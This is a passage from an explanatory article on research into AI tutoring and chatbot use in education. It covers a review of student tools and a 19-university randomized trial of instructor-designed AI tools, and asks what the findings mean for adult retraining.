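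One study in the review used records from an online mathematics course. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on practice problems that were easy to paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. In supervised tests, they then did relatively worse on the problems that were easy to paste. An adult in a hurry to finish a certificate would also be tempted to use a chatbot for the practice problems.

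Walker and colleagues also found that nobody yet knows whether the gains last. In some American studies, students still knew more three days to a week later, but that is a short time for somebody training for a new career. The review focuses on schools, but most of its studies of student tools took place in colleges, so it is more relevant to adult training than its subject suggests. It covers papers published up to June 2026, so it doesn't include the largest trial so far.

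Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) report that trial in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. It covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mainly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The researchers asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes and gave them technical help, then randomly assigned classes to use the tools straight away or wait a term. Some instructors built tutors that asked questions and withheld answers, and others had students interview simulated customers or managers.

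Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Li and colleagues found no clear change in attendance, homework or course ratings, and could not tell which of the many designs worked best.

This is good evidence that AI can improve a full-length course when a teacher fits it to the class. It does not show that AI can replace the teacher, because the instructors kept teaching and had to do extra work to design and adjust the tools. The students were also already at university, whereas many adults who need retraining have not studied for twenty years.

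Online teaching could at least reach more people. According to Jacobs, nearly 80 per cent of WIOA training is entirely in person and only 7 per cent is entirely online, which is a problem for anyone who lives far from a college. But much of the most useful training is practical. Nursing students need supervised hours with patients, and learner lorry drivers need time at the wheel. An AI tutor might let one instructor take forty trainees instead of twenty, but someone would still have to persuade hospitals to hire the trainees.
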